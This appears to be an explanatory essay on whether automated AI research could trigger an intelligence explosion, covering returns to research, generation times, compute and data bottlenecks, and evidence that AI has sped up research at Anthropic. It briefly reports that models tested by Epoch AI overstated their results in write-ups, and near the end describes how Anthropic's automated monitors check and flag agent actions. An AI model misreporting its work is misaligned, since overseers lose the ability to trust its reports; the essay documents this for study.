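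Naam also doubts the form of the equation, which assumes that each doubling of the workforce multiplies the pace of research by the same factor. He suspects that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling only adds the same amount. If so, going from a thousand researchers to a million would only double the pace, while the difficulty of finding new ideas kept multiplying. No workforce could then grow fast enough to offset this, and progress would fade whatever the other numbers were.

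A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a similar argument against Good. If designing machines is like playing chess, where added computing brings ever smaller gains, the rate of improvement might rise only with the logarithm of intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would then improve just three times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10, and intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The post concludes that anyone who predicts an explosion must show why machine design is different from chess.

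The history of AI research is a partial answer to the concern about diminishing returns. Efficiency has tripled every year while research effort also tripled every year. If returns to all research effort were logarithmic and ideas also got harder to find, efficiency growth would have slowed. However, past growth in effort came from different people with different ideas and from many new chips. Naam's evidence concerns copies of the same model, which may well reach diminishing returns sooner.

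The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas look at spending instead of researchers. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

Chan and colleagues wouldn't dispute that ideas are getting harder to find, since a β of 1.01 already means that a fixed staff improves software half as fast after each doubling. A rising price doesn't show that r is below 1, because the price of doubling the number of transistors rose steeply while r for chips was about 5. Spending is still a useful measure because it includes the hardware used for research. If most of the money behind past progress went on hardware, a company that could add only AI researchers would get less from them than the count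 of papers suggests.

### What would settle it

Better statistics on past progress may not help much, because labour and compute grew together and their effects are hard to separate. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and see how much each group discovered. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although only a few organisations can afford the large runs.

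Whether progress accelerates after full automation depends on r. One reader objected that it would be more useful to study which tasks AI still can't do, and whether AI systems are getting better at learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job. That research would show how near full automation is, but not the value of r.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute for the experiments. AI companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, a growing AI workforce could make a lot of progress with the chips a company already has.

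## What outside the software limits the speed of improvement?

Even with plenty of chips, a growing AI workforce has to wait for its improvements to take effect. If an automated researcher finds a better training method, the method can't help with the next discovery until someone has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. Those steps occupy hardware for days or months, and they may also need new data or human help. AI is far from being a self-sufficient mind that waits only for its own thinking, because it depends on these steps and on the factories that make its chips.

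### Improvement comes in rounds

In the growth equation behind most forecasts, progress is continuous, and every gain in software quality immediately enlarges the AI workforce. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that improvement comes in rounds. Each system helps build the next, but it can't start helping until it is running. He thinks recent models have neglected the length of these rounds, called the generation time.

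Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord's theorem is that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if:

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

Capability passes every finite level by some date if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If the total length is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the total gain is finite, capability can't grow by more than that total, even over infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish before some date, and by then capability has passed every finite level.

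The condition on time is hard to meet because the rounds have to shrink fast enough to keep their total time finite, for instance by halving each time. Suppose instead that the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Every round is shorter than the one before, but a thousand rounds take 7.5 years, a million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit.

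In the theorem, the size of the gains hardly affects whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the rounds get shorter in the way just described, and each multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it is a number with more than 600 digits. Yet it never becomes infinite. In the second, the rounds get shorter very slightly faster (the nth takes 1/n^1.01 years), and the nth round adds only 1/n to capability. Capability becomes infinite after about 101 years, even though the first million rounds, which take about 13½ years, add only about 14 units.

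The first case would feel far more explosive than the second to people living through it. The theorem therefore applies mainly to the strict definition of an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that years of progress could happen in months.

### What a shortest possible round does

Chalmers describes computer designers who run on the computers they design. Ord notes that the example goes back at least to 1985, when the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff used a version of it. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Every round brings the same gain, so the growth runs away only because the rounds get shorter.

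Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because nobody can make and install new hardware any faster. The rounds then take 2, 1, ½, ¼, ¼, ¼ … years.

| Time since the start | Speed if rounds keep halving | Speed if no round is shorter than 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
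| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The two histories are identical for three years and nine months. After that, the one with a minimum round length grows exponentially, and its graph never becomes vertical. It is still an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, because a doubling that once took two years now takes three months, so each year brings eight years' worth of progress at the original rate.

Ord finds it plausible that progress would start at the pace of human research, speed up as automation shortens each round of improvement, and then continue at a fast but constant exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Eventually capability would approach some ceiling and level off. The explosion could stop well before the limit of intelligence itself, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

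### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth can also keep accelerating after rounds stop getting shorter, if each round brings a larger gain than the last. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, the AI workforce improves continuously, and software quality would become infinite around month 19. If the workforce instead improved only when a new model arrived every three months, with their other numbers unchanged, the first round would raise software quality by about 40%, the fifth would raise it by 77%, and the tenth would multiply it by five. Nine doublings would take about 27 months instead of 17, and quality would stay finite at every date.

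The delay adds ten months and keeps progress from becoming infinite, but progress still grows faster than any exponential curve. Ord thinks this kind of growth becomes the default once models take account of rounds. It is rare in the smooth equations, where it occurs, for example, if capability grows in proportion to A × log A, where A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with log A.

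If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after during an intelligence explosion, many forecasters would take this as a sign that it was on course to become infinite. Ord's formula for this pattern, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, gives a rise of about 1,300-fold in a year but never becomes infinite. He adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle which kind of growth is under way, because the difference lies in what happens later.

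The letter r means different things in Ord's paper and in Chan and colleagues'. Ord writes the smooth equation as dA/dt = kA^r, where r is 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues define r as λ ÷ β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, and they are equal when β is 1. With Chan and colleagues' average values, both come to about 1.39, which makes them easy to confuse. If λ and β were half as large, Chan and colleagues' r would still be 1.39, but Ord's would be only about 1.20.

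His analysis also removes part of the problem with scales of intelligence. The choice of scale affects whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but it usually doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. On a few scales, an infinite value can still be misleading. If an AI's average time between mistakes became infinite, it would only mean that its reliability on that kind of task had reached 100%.

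### How long does a round take now?

The training run is probably the longest step. Chan and colleagues report that one can take three months or more, but they have no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress. They mention two ways to reduce the delay. Developers can keep improving the same model through post-training instead of pre-training a new one each time. Also, as training becomes more efficient, a model needs less of it to reach a given ability. If efficiency tripled every year, a three-month run would shrink to one month after a year and to about ten days after two.

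Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so developers have mostly used better methods to build more capable models instead of finishing training sooner. A company racing to automate research might choose to finish sooner. Ord describes the choice as one between larger gains and shorter rounds, and only shorter rounds let the gains compound more often.

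An AI agent can already rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, within seconds. But Ord doubts that an agent could get far by doing this repeatedly without changing the underlying model. Improving pre-training takes months and affects nearly everything the model can do. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. The changes that matter most tend to take the longest, and it is hard to see how software alone could make them all nearly instant.

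Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns against taking too much comfort from his argument. If automation made research ten times as fast without otherwise changing the shape of the curve, people would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Must experiments grow with the models?

Developers run a long series of experiments before a training run. In 2024, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute. That doesn't seem unusual, since Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. A larger workforce would think of more experiments, but it couldn't run more experiments of the same size on the same chips. How much this limit matters depends on how well careful thought can replace trial and error.

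In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether compute can substitute for researchers, using the history of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A large resulting increase in compute per employee would suggest that the two can substitute for each other, while little change would suggest that each needs the other.

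The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. It is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed stock of compute. If it is below 1, the fixed stock limits research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

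Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute a weak constraint. But an experiment on a small model may be a poor guide to a large one. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the leading models, compute should be measured by how many nearly full-sized experiments a company can afford. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

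Better algorithms wouldn't remove that limit. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the final training run more powerful by the same factor, and the experiments have to scale up to match it.

The lower estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumes that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, even though they wanted to measure its effect. They acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The fraction comes from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of the company's research compute that year. The two sources may define research and training differently.

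The higher estimate is also uncertain. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and its employee counts include people who do no research. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced compute, the estimate fell from 2.58, above the critical value, to 0.89, below it.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems fair. They point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases. If a test at a thousandth of full size were a reliable guide, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized test. A fixed saving like this would raise the limit that compute sets on progress once, without removing it. But AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating could keep raising that limit, and this may be the most valuable skill they could have in a company that can't get more chips.

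### Improvements that only work at large scale

Compute also affects how much an improvement helps once somebody has found it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, undid well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Undoing most of the improvements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Undoing all of them together raised it by a factor of about 8, compared with the 22 they would have got by multiplying the separate effects. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100.

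Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they trained models of different sizes. They mainly compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network that developers often used for language before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer therefore became more valuable as developers bought more chips. Extending the trend to the amounts of compute in use by 2023, the researchers estimate that even an early style of transformer was about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM.

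Another change of this kind was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. The gains that could be accounted for came to a factor of 3,360 in total, and these two changes supplied 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

This makes it hard to say how fast algorithms have been improving. A company could invent nothing new for years and simply train the same modern design with more compute each year. Its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a standard transformer, because they would always be exactly twice as good as the transformer.

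An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips might also overlook the best ideas, because a method that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

But their own evidence comes from very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has more than 20,000 times as many, so the figure of 350 depends on a trend continuing far beyond the experiments. They warn that small errors in the trend would change the figure a lot. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models and most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning.

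Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scales but offer another possible reason. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had a strong incentive to look for methods that work well with more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could search for methods that work better at a fixed scale. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because few people have had a reason to look for them.

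### Data and the tasks that still need people

Training data may run short before chips do. According to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better at a task than they are. In mathematics, coding and much of AI research, systems can instead learn from attempts that a program can check, but this is slower and more expensive when the checking has to happen outside a computer.

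A shortage of data would matter more if much of what people call algorithmic progress has come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that it has. They distinguish filtering the internet for good text, which seems to help only once, from creating practice problems for reinforcement learning, which are easier to keep producing and which AI systems could help design. But they also cite research suggesting that most better algorithms let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

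Some research tasks may need people for a long time, and these could limit the pace of progress once AI has sped up the rest. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes a model in which AI never takes over every task, but the share left to people keeps shrinking. In this model, progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each chip both grow fast enough. If only the work per chip grows, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress. If only AI's share of tasks grows, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work.

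Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that AI is taking over tasks quickly enough for an intelligence explosion. On a scale where anything above 1 is sufficient, the growth in AI's share of tasks scores 3.45, but efficiency scores only 1.07. He then varied his assumptions 200,000 times within the ranges that published studies suggest. An explosion followed in 49% of cases, though he says this isn't the probability of one. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of cases.

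His result suggests that a few stubborn tasks might not stop an explosion, which weakens the case for relying on them to prevent one. But his model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Any shortage of chips for experiments or training would be an additional obstacle.

### Chips, factories and revenue

All these limits are tightest when the stock of hardware is fixed, but over several years it grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and AI can help increase that capacity.

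*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, treats the classic scenario of AI improving its own software as one of three feedback loops. In the other two, AI designs better chips or helps to manufacture more of them. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the group estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

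These judgements have only qualitative explanations behind them, but the order makes sense. The r for chips has been about 5 by one measure. Better chips haven't meant more chip researchers so far, but with automation they would. Making more copies of an existing chip doesn't require a discovery.

But each round is slow because a new chip factory takes years to build and equip, so the loops that Forethought considers most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest to begin.

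*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one economic model. Progress in one field of research raises productivity in others, as when better chips help software researchers. Automation also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this means that each dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

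In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth reaches infinity within six years, and tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result as long as automation advances fast enough. Ord's argument applies here too, because the simulation is a smooth model in which improvements take effect at once. If building a factory took some minimum time, growth would stay finite, and the period of very fast growth might well come later than six years.

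Several feedback loops can together accelerate progress even if each is too weak to do so alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, this happens if the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. Their rough estimate of 9% a point, against a threshold of 15%, gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6. If loops through revenue, chips and data added another 0.5, the total would be 1.1, enough for progress to accelerate. Nobody has yet measured these loops, and doing so would require estimates of five more quantities.

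The feedback loop in which an AI company's sales pay for more hardware may already be quite strong. The revenue of AI companies has roughly tripled each year, although investors still pay for most of their spending. The loop that runs through national income has hardly started, since AI has had a much smaller effect on the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

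The research on these loops comes from a small group of people. Halperin co-wrote both economic papers, and Davidson and his co-author Anton Korinek also worked on Chan and colleagues' paper. Agreement among the three papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

An explosion of this kind would fit Chollet's view of intelligence better than Yudkowsky's, because no mind makes itself smarter in isolation. AI systems, engineers, factories, customers and investors improve one another's work, much as Chollet says civilisation has always improved itself. He expected steady progress, but progress could speed up if AI can do more and more of the research and factory work and its earnings pay for more AI.

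The speed of improvement would also depend on many people's consent. A new data centre needs land, electricity and planning permission, whereas a new algorithm can spread through an existing one without anyone outside noticing. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

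## How far has AI gone in speeding up AI research?

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them and led a growing share of the research. At Anthropic, they had probably also sped up progress, perhaps roughly doubling its pace. Nobody has shown that this acceleration can sustain itself. Commentators often cite the same company figures as evidence that AI does much of the work, that it speeds up progress, and that the acceleration can sustain itself. But AI can do much of a company's work without speeding up progress, and faster progress need not be self-sustaining.

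### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, so most of the AI's code added to what people used to write rather than replacing it. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

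Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that eight times as much code still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. His calculation assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Code is only part of AI research, so Anthropic has begun to measure the rest. It grades work on a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. AL5 would require an AI to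 notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy the solution.

AI's share of the work can be misleading when AI also creates new work. Suppose staff keep doing the same 100 tasks, and Claude leads 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 26% of all tasks without taking over any of the original 100. Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records, which are probably a better guide to who did a task than to how much it mattered.

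OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't describe all of OpenAI's research. The figures may also understate how much the agents have improved if staff give better agents harder tasks.

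METR tests models on standard tasks instead of everyday work. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

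By the same definition, OpenAI's agents have a horizon of only a few hours in their everyday work, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. This may be partly because METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast.

The gap is wider for tasks that AI can do reliably. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, even though he had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Reliability matters because failures create work for people. If five out of ten results are bad, a researcher still has to find out which five.

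The company figures and METR's tests are good evidence that AI does much of the work in AI research, especially the coding, but weaker evidence about the parts that require new ideas.

### Can AI do the inventive part?

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence that models can invent one.

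In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the pattern matches Epoch AI's test. The agents could build and run experiments but fell short in interpreting the results.

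*TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, gives a more favourable picture. It covers eight open-ended AI research tasks. To separate judgement from programming, the model or person being tested designs the experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent always runs the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared models with the best human attempt at each task. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 for the same progress. Models' efficiency in using compute on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

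Skill of this kind could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

The three studies are compatible, partly because they tested different abilities. Choosing a good next experiment on a task someone else has set is easier than inventing a method nobody has asked for. They also tested different models, and Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, so some of the weakness Epoch AI found may already be gone. However, in November Epoch AI also tried six models, including the more recent Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

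### Has the pace of progress doubled?

The best evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from inside Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews with key employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

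Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

Outsiders could easily have missed this, because part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three that finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Adding the recent internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. It also raises the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

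METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that the number is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In the public part of its reasoning, METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster, which rules out one obvious alternative explanation. Interviews and surveys of staff were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR also judged that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since then.

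Readers can't follow the rest of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's staff saw that evidence and still disagreed about how to interpret it. The figure is best read as an informed guess.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies it works with give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

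If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. AI then makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, or between 1.2 and 2.1 times using METR's lower and upper figures for the pace. So METR's estimate doesn't conflict with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

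### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers.

METR (2026) had also found problems with an earlier, more formal survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It noted that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answer choices.

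Trials are also becoming harder to run. In August 2025, METR began a second study of open-source software developers, with 10 people from its first study and 47 new ones. Among the new recruits, AI changed the time tasks took by only about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. But METR (2026) concluded that AI tools had probably sped developers up by late 2025, and that the trial did not show how large the speedup was. The trial may have missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI.

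If waiting for training runs and experiments originally took about 45% of a project's time, a true twelvefold gain for individuals could still make a company only twice as fast.

Researchers disagree widely about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall AI progress. When Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold productivity gain, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a gain of only about fivefold would be enough, if productivity means how much faster people work. Even a perfectly accurate survey of productivity would therefore leave the effect on overall progress unclear.

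### Other explanations for the acceleration

Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but thinks much of the public record reflects a company catching up with its rivals. METR similarly acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace in 2026 look like an acceleration.

Better methods may also have contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which people could have invented without AI's help. But OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, well within METR's comparison period, so the arrival of these models doesn't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025.

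Garicano and Imas, whose study of spending suggested that ideas were getting harder to find, conclude that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This may contradict METR less than it seems to, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is only one of a company's expenses. Companies also pay to run AI agents, and that money could count as extra spending in the economists' analysis and as a contribution from AI in METR's.

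The index may exaggerate AI's general progress because it concentrates on tasks that a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. But METR found that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

AI has therefore probably raised the pace of progress at Anthropic. The size of the effect is much less certain, and METR didn't examine any other company in this way.

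### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

AI is self-improving in a weak sense, since Claude helps make better versions of itself. But a doubling of the pace of AI research is little evidence for the stronger claim that the acceleration is self-sustaining and would continue without more staff or chips.

Suppose that growth in staff and chips would by itself produce one unit of progress a year, and that each unit of progress adds another half a unit by improving the AI researchers. That half adds a quarter, the quarter adds an eighth, and so on:

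1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

The pace doubles and then stays there. If staff and chips stopped growing, progress would fade. The table gives the eventual pace for loops of different strengths, assuming that each loop's strength stays constant and outside inputs keep growing steadily.

| Further progress that each unit of progress adds | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
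| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A strength of only about 0.4 is enough to produce the factor of 1.7 implied by METR's central figures. That is fairly close to the 0.6 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimates, and well below the threshold of 1.

The table also shows that progress could become fast even below the threshold. At a strength of 0.9, companies that kept adding staff and chips would eventually make ten years of progress in one. That would be an intelligence explosion, even though it depended on outside inputs throughout. Each small increase in strength matters more as the total gets closer to 1.

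The loop is probably getting stronger as AI takes over more tasks. Chan and colleagues judged in September that newer systems were approaching the threshold. In its summary (reprinted in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. METR also saw no evidence that shortages of ideas, compute or data would stop progress within the next 12 months. But its staff changed their minds about these bottlenecks several times as they received more information, and were not confident in their conclusions.

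Nobody has yet been able to observe whether the acceleration sustains itself, because staff, chips and spending have all kept growing.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that and how soon. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies.

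Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group was not representative of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, finding many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through recommendations, and those most interested in the subject may have been more likely to accept.

AI has moved quickly toward some of what the interviewees expected. Four of them described progress from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of more than 40 hours. Little more than a year later, METR reported a figure of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

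Forecasters have mostly been moving their dates earlier. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All of the update's contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

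The main evidence for the forecast was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The forecast is therefore not independent evidence of the speed-up, and it would be weaker if the estimate turned out to be wrong.

Naam draws the opposite lesson from OpenAI's and Google's data on everyday work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the original *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. If reliability keeps lagging, people will have to stay involved for longer than the benchmark trends suggest. But Naam's comparison covers only a few months, as does the rise from 1% to 26% that makes full automation by the end of 2027 look plausible on a graph.

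### Where people and shared computers enter the loop

METR learned from Anthropic that AI speeds up the company's research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. McCandlish summarized METR's findings as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic's employees mostly set the tasks for AI agents and judge the results, and see very little of what happens in between. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

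According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, so human review has become the constraint.

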